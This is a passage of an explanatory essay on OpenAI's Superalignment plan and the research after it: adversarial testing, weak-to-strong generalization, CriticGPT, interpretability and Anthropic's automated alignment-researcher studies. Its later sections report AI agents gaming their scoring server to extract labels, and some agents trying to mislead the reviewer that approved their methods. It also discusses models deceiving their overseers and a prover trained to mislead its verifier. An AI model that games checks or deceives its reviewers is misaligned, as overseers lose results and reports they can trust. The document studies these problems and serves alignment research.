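Leike admitted that nobody understood when models generalize well. An early OpenAI model followed instructions in other languages even though its training examples were almost all in English. But ChatGPT, which was trained to refuse to help with crimes, often helped when users asked it to play a role.

### Checks kept out of training

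Leike divided the team's methods into those for training a model and those for validating it afterward. A validation test has to stay out of training, because a model trained on the test may learn only to pass it. The lie-detector experiment breaks this rule when it uses the same detector for both training and validation.

OpenAI called the automated search for bad behavior "robustness". In this step, the company could train a small successor by the lie-detector method, then have other models hold thousands of conversations with it to look for lies that the detector missed.

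Researchers might use automated interpretability to find evidence that the model which wrote the proposal internally represented the experiment as worthless. They can read and change every value in a neural network, and Leike thought it would be crazy not to use that. But he considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, and the tools were crude. In one OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and Leike said the explanations generally weren't very good. Researchers had also found a neuron that was active in text about Canada. To show that it represented Canada, they would have to edit the text and check that the neuron turned off.

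Leike also suggested that OpenAI could train one automated researcher with scalable oversight and another with generalization methods, then have each check the other's answers. Two models trained in different ways are less likely to make the same mistake, so this partly addresses the worry about shared errors. However, both might start from the same pretrained model and inherit its blind spots.

The stress tests, or adversarial testing, were meant to show how far people could trust the other checks. Leike wanted to give the deliberately misaligned models a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and see how much help they needed to get past the checks. In the example, researchers could train a model to slip worthless experiments into its proposals. If the reviewers, critics and interpretability tools all missed those experiments, OpenAI would know not to rely on those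 checks for a real proposal.

thezvi doubted that such tests would find the problems that matter, because people can only plant the kinds of misalignment they have already thought of. He also argued that developers who fix every problem their tests reveal will end up selecting models whose problems the tests can't see. Akash Wasil made a similar criticism in December 2022, in *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan*. The discriminator-critique gap was the closest thing he had found to a measure of deception, but he didn't expect it to work on powerful systems with a reason to deceive their developers. Ladish quoted Yudkowsky's warning that people can learn a great deal from weak systems but have to get alignment right on the first try that is dangerous enough to matter.

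Leike answered that lying consistently is hard. A deceptive model would have to fool human judges assisted by AI, give consistent answers under questioning and show no sign of the deception in its internal activity. The adversarial tests would give some idea of how hard that is. This argument is stronger if the checks fail for different reasons, but nobody had shown that they do.

Leike worried more about systems whose alignment was uncertain than about obviously misaligned ones. He imagined a company that could earn a billion dollars a week from a new system while a few experts still had doubts. The company might delay the release for a week, then another, until the pressure became too great. In his December 2022 post, he had written that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. That rule would prevent the failure he imagined only if the company's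 leaders followed it.

### From one trusted researcher to the next

If an automated researcher passed the checks, OpenAI could buy more chips and run more copies. Leike expected the copies to start by working out how to align a better version of themselves, not superintelligence. That version would then do the same for its successor. He thought the final solution would look quite different from current methods and might include mathematical guarantees. People would stay involved throughout, though they would understand less and less of the detail.

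In the example, a flaw that survives to this stage does more damage than a single bad paper, because OpenAI then uses the flawed lie-detector method on its next model. That model learns to lie undetected and helps to judge the model after it. thezvi compared the process to a game of telephone, in which each player passes on a slightly worse copy of the message.

This disagreement depends on whether the chance of failure falls or rises as each system aligns the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each system has a 95% chance of properly aligning its successor. The chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each new system is a better alignment researcher, so that the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves every time, all ten handovers succeed about 90% of the time. Leike hoped for something like the second case, in which systems with more "brain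 power" make more progress on alignment. thezvi expected the reverse, because the one doing the aligning is always less capable than the system it has to align. If he is right, the chance of failure rises with every handover, and the chance that all ten succeed is below 60%.

### Whether alignment would finish first

An automated alignment researcher would also be good at making AI more capable. When OpenAI announced the team, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said the plan was to build AGI in four years "and then tell it to solve alignment". Ladish had already argued that an unaligned AGI is far easier to build than an aligned one, so an assistant that speeds up both kinds of research could make things worse.

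Leike had written in March 2022 that machine learning research would probably become automated anyway once models were good enough, so his project wouldn't change the overall pace. Ladish found this a strange reply because it doesn't explain why the outcome would be fine. Leike gave Filan a better reply, which was that far fewer people worked on alignment than on capabilities, so alignment would gain proportionally more if both groups got the same amount of automated labor. Training a new large model also takes months, during which people can keep using the current one for alignment research.

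That answer depends on alignment getting an equal share of the labor, and Wasil didn't expect it to. By his count, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 working mainly on alignment in late 2022. He predicted that competition would push companies to use their AI assistants mostly for capabilities research, which he also thought was easier to automate because it has clearer measures of success. Carlsmith agreed in a later exchange that capabilities research may well be easier to automate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he took some comfort in capabilities research having evaluation problems too, which could slow its automation.

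The Superalignment team's shortage of compute fits Wasil's prediction and is a reason to doubt that an AI company would carry out the plan as written. But the shortage has no bearing on whether people can recognize a flawed proposal or whether a critique model will report one.

The four-year deadline was the easiest part of the plan to doubt. Leike wanted the automated researcher mostly built within a year after the two years set aside for research problems, which left it about a year to solve the rest of the problem. Christiano had warned in the 2022 discussion that some alignment work might have to happen in sequence, so extra workers couldn't speed it up much. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15% chance of succeeding in four years. Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year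 earlier, but noted that succeeding within four years could be much harder.

He also treated the deadline as flexible. His team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough to be very useful. If models were still too weak in 2027, the team would miss its goal, but the danger would also be further off. Filan asked about the worse case, in which models become capable enough on schedule but scalable oversight or interpretability proves harder than expected. Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public it had failed, then either find a way to get more time or reconsider the whole approach.

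## What the team's experiments had shown

Only experiments could settle some of these disagreements, and the Superalignment team had begun to run them. OpenAI published the team's first paper in December 2023, five months after founding the team. Three more came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had closed the team. Executives could have known most of these results when they closed it, but outsiders had seen only the first paper.

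### A small model supervises a large one

The plan needed a way to train a model on work that people can't judge reliably. Nobody could test this directly in 2023, because no model was much smarter than people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence. Its ten primary authors credit the project to the team's Generalization group, and Leike and Sutskever are also listed as authors. Izmailov moved to research on reasoning while the team still existed, according to the speaker biographies for OpenAI's *Virtual Event* about the paper.

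The researchers hoped that a large model trained on a small model's answers could avoid learning the small model's mistakes, because a large pretrained model has probably already learned most of what a task requires. The small model would then only have to make clear which task it is.

Each experiment had three steps. They involve fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task.

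1. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, then had it answer new questions. Its answers, including the wrong ones, became the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, shows how well the large model can do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

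PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so weak supervision closed half the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached 90% would have a PGR of 1.

Researchers can calculate PGR only if they have the correct answers, which nobody would have for tasks too hard for people. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the correct answers repeatedly during development, which could make the methods look better than they are. To guard against this, they kept GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

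All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The researchers tried three kinds of task. The first used 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modeling, in which the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred. This task is the closest of the three to real alignment work, because RLHF uses such predictions to train chatbots.

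### Good results on language, poor ones on reward modeling

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, even with plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. How much better depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of the most successful method |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even for very wide gaps; often above 0.5 for the largest students | With the smallest supervisor and largest student, median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 |
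| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | Improvement of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

The large improvement on language questions came from an auxiliary confidence loss, a change to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own judgment. Instead of training the student to match the weak label alone, the researchers trained it to match a mixture:

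target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own yes-or-no answer

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rose to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that the answer is yes, but the student leans toward yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student toward yes even though its supervisor leaned toward no.

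Training the student to trust its confident answers works well if it is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, but it also reinforces the student's confident mistakes. When supervisor and student were close in size, this method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The researchers also set the student's threshold for "yes" so that half the answers in each batch would be yes. This suited their datasets, which they had balanced that way, but a reviewer of alignment proposals wouldn't know in advance what fraction are sound.

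For chess, the researchers used bootstrapping. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still, and so on up to the student. This is a small-scale version of the plan's last step, in which each trusted system helps to align the next. Several short handovers worked better than one long one in chess, but bootstrapping helped only a little on language questions in early tests and not at all on reward modeling. Even in chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

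On reward modeling, the most successful legitimate method was to train the models first on the text of the conversations, without showing them which answers people preferred. The researchers raised PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4 by also stopping training at the best point, but they called this "cheating" because they needed the correct answers to find that point. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's summary of the paper, says the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

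The results therefore support one part of the plan, the hope that a model can learn from people to judge work that they can't judge reliably themselves. They also support the team's reason for existing, since the poor reward-modeling results suggest that ordinary RLHF will work badly on models much smarter than people. But Burns and colleagues measured only how accurate the reward models were. They didn't train a chatbot with one, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot would learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which was Wentworth's main worry about training on human judgments.

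### How the experiment differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept, not solutions to deploy. They discussed two main differences between their experiment and people supervising a superintelligence, both of which could make their results too optimistic.

One difference between the experiment and the supervision of a superintelligence is that a superintelligence would probably be very good at predicting what people will say, because it would have learned from a huge amount of human writing. If people trained it on their own judgments, it might learn to give the answers they would give, including their mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating the small models that supervised them, and larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did.

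The researchers tested an extreme version of this problem by adding a sentence to each question that told the student its supervisor's answer. The student could then match the weak labels by copying. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is the most worrying result in the paper. A real superintelligence would have to predict people's judgments instead of being given them, so the problem would be less extreme, but nobody knows how much less.

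The other difference is that the large models had probably seen people do similar tasks well in their pretraining data, which probably included some of the science questions in some form. A superintelligence might have abilities that no person has ever demonstrated in writing, and those could be harder to draw out. To check this, the researchers had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise newer vision models that had learned from unlabeled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the images correctly, the best model it supervised 64.2%, and that same model trained on correct labels 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. This result is reassuring, but classifying images is very different from doing research.

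In an appendix, the researchers listed the assumptions behind using these methods in the Superalignment plan. They assumed, for example, that a pretrained model would not already have long-term goals or be deceiving its developers, and that moderately superhuman models would exist for long enough to complete the work. They said these assumptions might not be valid. Several objections to the plan concern what happens if the assumptions are false, and the experiments couldn't answer those objections.

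More compute would probably not have settled much, and the team mostly needed better methods and a more realistic experiment. The researchers had already used GPT-4, and larger students sometimes gave worse results. On chess, PGR fell as students grew. Longer training could also hurt. In reward modeling with a wide gap between the models, the student's accuracy often started to fall before it had finished one pass through the training data, because it was learning the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later mathematical analysis, also attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the strong model too long.

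### A model that criticizes code

The plan also relied on AI assistants to help people judge difficult work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code. The five lead authors credit the work to the Superalignment team's scalable oversight group. Leike is listed as the sixth author, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

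The method used to train CriticGPT resembles the planted-flaw test that Leike had proposed. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them. The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The code was in Python, and the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with the language. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought some programmers could surely still beat the model.

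CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. When contractors worked with it, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it 60% of the time. This is good evidence for Leike's weaker claim, that people judge work better with AI help.

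The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers. But that selection is also useful to a company that has far more answers than people can check.

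McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot would improve if its human judges used CriticGPT. They skipped that experiment because of the expense and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They noted that this might not hold if the critic introduced consistent biases of its own. With more resources, they could have answered the question, but they would have had to spend money on human labels as well as chips.

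Even a good result would have left the harder part of the plan untested. The programs were short, and CriticGPT was only the first step of recursive reward modeling, in which assistants help people train better assistants. The researchers did not know whether the next step would work. In June 2024, about six weeks after the team closed, OpenAI announced that it was starting to build similar critics into its process for training ChatGPT, so the company evidently still saw some value in this part of the research.

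### Features inside GPT-4

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) is about interpretability, one of the plan's methods for checking a model after training. Leo Gao did most of the engineering and experiments, with Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu as core contributors. The researchers credit the project to the Superalignment team's Interpretability group. Three other authors, Gabriel Goh, Rajan Troll and Alec Radford, contributed mainly ideas and advice and may not have belonged to the team. The researchers thank Leike and Sutskever for leading the team, and another colleague for supporting the work after they left.

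Before the team existed, OpenAI had produced explanations of GPT-2's neurons, but most were poor. Single neurons are hard to explain partly because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network used to find more meaningful units. It describes the model's internal activity at one point using a few "features" from a very long list, then tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. One feature the researchers found this way in GPT-4 was active in phrases about people or things being flawed.

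To keep the descriptions short, Gao and colleagues kept only the *k* most active features and set the rest to zero. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In large autoencoders, many features often stop responding to anything. In the researchers' tests, this happened to up to 90% of features without countermeasures, but to only 7% in the 16-million-feature autoencoder. Reconstructions improved predictably as the autoencoders got larger.

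But the autoencoder's reconstruction left out a lot of GPT-4's activity. When the researchers replaced the original activity with the reconstruction, the model's predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 had been deceiving people, the signs could have been in the part that was lost. Many features also had no clear meaning, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says the company had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. The researchers left practical uses, such as detecting unusual behavior, for later.

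This project had the clearest use for more compute of the four. OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. One billion is about 60 times as many as the team had, and one trillion about 60,000 times. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to achieve the same accuracy. So the shortage of compute could have held this research back, although people couldn't determine whether they had interpreted a feature correctly just by adding more chips. Even a complete list of features at one point in the network wouldn't explain how the model uses them.

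### Solutions that people can follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to make a model's work easier to check. Kirchner and Chen had also worked on the weak-to-strong paper. They led this project and credit it to the Superalignment Games group. Their coauthors were McAleese, Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, the last three of whom had left OpenAI by the time of publication.

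They first trained a model to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes as this training went on. The team had warned that training for results can make a model's work harder to judge, and this happened even with grade-school math.

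The researchers then turned training into a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover to produce solutions that the verifier rated as correct, rewarding it for correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data before the next round.

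Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and people got better and faster at judging them, although the researchers had trained the prover to convince only a small model. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as before training and much more often correct. But they were less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. They suggested that a second model could rewrite an accurate solution in a readable form, an idea that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* later took up.

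The sneaky role is a small version of the plan's stress tests, since the researchers deliberately trained a model to mislead its judge. Its mistakes became subtler, and people seemed to catch fewer of them, but that finding comes from a pilot study the researchers considered flawed. The game also depended on the verifier's size. It worked well when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round.

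The method's main limitation is that it requires problems with known answers, which the researchers needed to decide which solutions to reward. Open problems in alignment don't have known answers. The researchers hoped that a model trained to be clear on problems with known answers would stay clear on others, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this. More compute would have let them try harder mathematics or programming, but it wouldn't have given them answers to unsolved problems.

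### How the program looked in mid-2024

By the standard OpenAI set in 2023, the program had not succeeded. None of the four papers describes an automated alignment researcher, and nobody had shown that the team's checks could catch a capable model that was hiding its goals. The team had made much more progress on training methods than on finding out whether a trained model could be trusted.

The team's experiments didn't show the usual signs of a failing program, such as results that stop improving or need more and more excuses. The team had found several simple changes that helped, and it had published its own worst result, the collapse in PGR when students could copy their supervisors. Other researchers also thought the work was worth publishing. Burns and colleagues presented theirs at ICML in 2024 and Gao and colleagues theirs at ICLR in 2025, both leading machine learning conferences.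 The best case for calling the program a failure was reward modeling, the task closest to OpenAI's products, because the team's most effective method for language questions didn't work on it. An executive deciding where to send chips in early 2024 could reasonably have been unimpressed.

The team's research looked like an early program, with some promising methods and most of the difficult tests still to come. Leike had allowed about two years for the research problems, and the team had existed for ten months. The results don't justify much more confidence in the plan. Critics such as thezvi and Wentworth mainly feared models capable enough to fool the people and tools checking them. The team hadn't yet tested its methods on a model like that, so these critics could have accepted every number in the papers without changing their minds.

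## What happened to the approach after May 2024

Researchers elsewhere kept working on the approach after the team closed, and it is doubtful that work stopped even at OpenAI. An argument that the closure shows the method was bad therefore can't safely assume that researchers stopped working on it. Leike took the research program to Anthropic two weeks after resigning. In 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of the Superalignment team's first paper, and scored far higher than two human researchers had. But the agents cheated, and one of their methods made no measurable difference when Anthropic tried it on a commercial model.

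### Where the researchers went

Leike announced on May 28, 2024, that he was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, the main parts of the Superalignment team's program. Early in 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* described him as the leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In September, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Evan Hubinger as the team's leader, so Leike may have changed jobs within the company.

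By late August 2024, Goldman could name eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI. They included Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had co-led the project on making solutions easier to check, and Jeffrey Wu, a core contributor to the interpretability project. Schulman left for Anthropic less than three months after OpenAI put him in charge of alignment research, and stayed there about six months. Schulman, Leike and Wu had written OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, so none of the three people behind it still worked at the company.

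Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. He thought the departures were "just people sort of individually giving up". This is one critic's count, and it covers more people than the Superalignment team. It also doesn't show how many of those who left continued the same research elsewhere. Kirchner did, since he co-wrote both Anthropic studies described below.

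Of the Superalignment plan's two leaders, Sutskever is the one who may have moved away from it. He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which by August 2026 had raised $7 billion and hired more than 50 people, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The Superalignment team expected to align language models one generation at a time. Sutskever believes that scaling up such models brings diminishing returns and wants a completely different technical route, according to 余 (2026) in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. SSI also meant to go straight to safe superintelligence without releasing products along the way. These differences are mainly about how to build capable AI, though, and Sutskever could still want an automated researcher to help align whatever he builds. Globes called the company's operations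 a mystery, so outsiders can't tell whether he does.

### Alignment research at OpenAI

Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the team's members stayed at OpenAI and moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. The research therefore didn't stop when the team closed, but it is harder to say how much of it was left by late 2026.

OpenAI kept the goal of automating research. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives more detail and also covers where the agents' performance is still uneven.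 The agents finished 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

These figures cover AI research in general, not the alignment-specific tasks the Superalignment team had meant to automate. OpenAI has clearly made progress on automating the general work. Kahn's article also covers the company's hopes and fears about automating alignment research, so OpenAI had not abandoned the team's central idea. But the published figures give no reason to doubt Wasil's prediction that companies would use their AI researchers mostly to make AI more capable.

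OpenAI's research leadership still took superintelligence seriously. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. One essay published two years after the closure can't show what executives thought in 2024, but it fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI closed the team because management had decided the danger was imaginary.

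According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until the July 2026 reorganization, had also worked on model alignment. Alignment research at OpenAI had therefore never depended on one team.

On this evidence, OpenAI disbanded a team that worked only on this problem and had a deadline for solving it, though nobody has shown that the company abandoned the line of research.

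### AI agents work on the team's old problem

The most direct continuation of the program came from Anthropic in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) combined two parts of the approach by having AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong generalization. Leike and Kirchner are two of its five authors.

As in the 2023 experiments, a weak model supervised a strong one, the student. The researchers measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means that the student closed the whole gap. Both models were small and freely available, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) for the supervisor and 4 billion for the student. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer. On a very similar task, the Superalignment team had usually reached a PGR of only about 0.1 with plain fine-tuning.

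Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each agent proposed ideas, ran its own experiments and posted its findings to a shared forum. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The run cost about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours in total, a seventh of what the agents used. But $22 an hour is cheap for research labor, and the plan had always depended on running many copies at once.

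The agents did better when researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic reported that without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow made them do worse because it made them run full experiments before they had used small tests to check whether an idea made sense.

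One of the agents' methods starts from the student's own opinion, before any training, about which answer is better. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of questions, then combines the two opinions by Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gives answer A a 20% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks A. On questions like this one, the supervisor picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. The chance that A is better is then

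(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.30

so training pushes the student toward B, against its supervisor's choice. The method then re-estimates the supervisor's reliability using the trained student, and repeats the process. It reached a PGR of 0.78. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used in 2023 also let the student overrule its supervisor, but it didn't estimate where the supervisor was likely to be wrong.

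Wen and colleagues could follow all of the agents' ideas, and understanding and checking those ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Leike's claim that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, at least when every idea comes with a score.

### Whether the methods carry over

To check whether the agents' methods worked on more than one dataset, the researchers tried two of them on math and coding problems, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers could adjust the settings but not the method. The better method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

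They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the company's usual training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call it the agents' best method. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would do on a commercial model. The researchers suspected they had drawn out the large model's opinions badly by only asking it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

 

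People need the correct answers to choose a method but not to run it, so they could choose one on problems they can grade and use it on problems they can't, as long as it works about as well there. One failed trial of one method doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that the 0.97 can't be assumed to hold beyond the two small models and one kind of data it was measured on.

### How the agents cheated

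The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some extracted the labels by changing one prediction at a time, since a rise in the PGR meant the new prediction was right. Others trained many copies of a model with different random starting values and kept whichever happened to score best. On math problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and skipped the supervisor, and on coding problems, agents ran the programs.

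The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected and ran the main search on the chat data because it was harder to exploit.

People could recognize all of these tricks once they looked, but nobody has a list of correct answers for an open alignment problem, so a trick there might be mistaken for a discovery. Anthropic said that it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result didn't mean its models were general-purpose alignment scientists.

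### Ten known alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar agents a more practical job in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train the problem out of a small model. Each method had about 30 minutes to run on one chip.

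The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scores 0%, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

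The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score a task. The researchers had also kept one test hidden for each of the ten failures, and the top method improved on the original model in all of them. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study offered, although the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

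Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and luck inflates the agents' result because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

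One early trial resembles the handovers in the plan's last step. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes weaker systems can align stronger ones, but the two models were close in ability, and the unfinished one had already received some alignment training. The agent was also optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and that audit covered only the ten failures. Testing thezvi's worry that small errors could build up over many generations would require an experiment with many generations.

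The researchers caught cheating less often than in April, confirming it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their methods. The reviewer and the agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues added that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one could do more damage.

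### Leike's assessment in January 2026

The two studies cover problems where results can be scored. Before either came out, Leike (2026) discussed the other problems in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, and that he thought the automated alignment researcher was close.

By then Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Leike's team, running standard experiments mostly by itself and reading most of the transcripts in which researchers look for bad behavior. It had also passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. Leike expected such models to reach the level of a human researcher through a series of small improvements, so people could improve the safeguards a little at a time.

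Leike had been nervous in early 2025, when several new models lied or cheated on tests. Later models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behavior and another judges the result. Training on fairly simple data had nearly eliminated some kinds of misbehavior. Leike called these audits very imperfect. Six months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Good audit scores evidently don't guarantee good behavior from more capable agents at every company.

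Leike also wrote that aligning superintelligence was still an unsolved problem. He said researchers were working "on easy mode", because they could still read and understand what their models produced. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for tasks that are hard to do and hard to grade, and hadn't made much progress. The team didn't really know why, but its best guess was that the tasks for which it had labels didn't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to add.

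This is the most serious setback for the approach since the closure, and the plan's own designer reported it. Alignment research is one of these hard-to-grade tasks. Leike answered that researchers have made many parts of the field measurable, for example with PGR. Where they haven't, he said, models could try many ideas, discard the poor ones and replicate the most interesting results. He added that decisions requiring research taste took up only a small fraction of his team's time.

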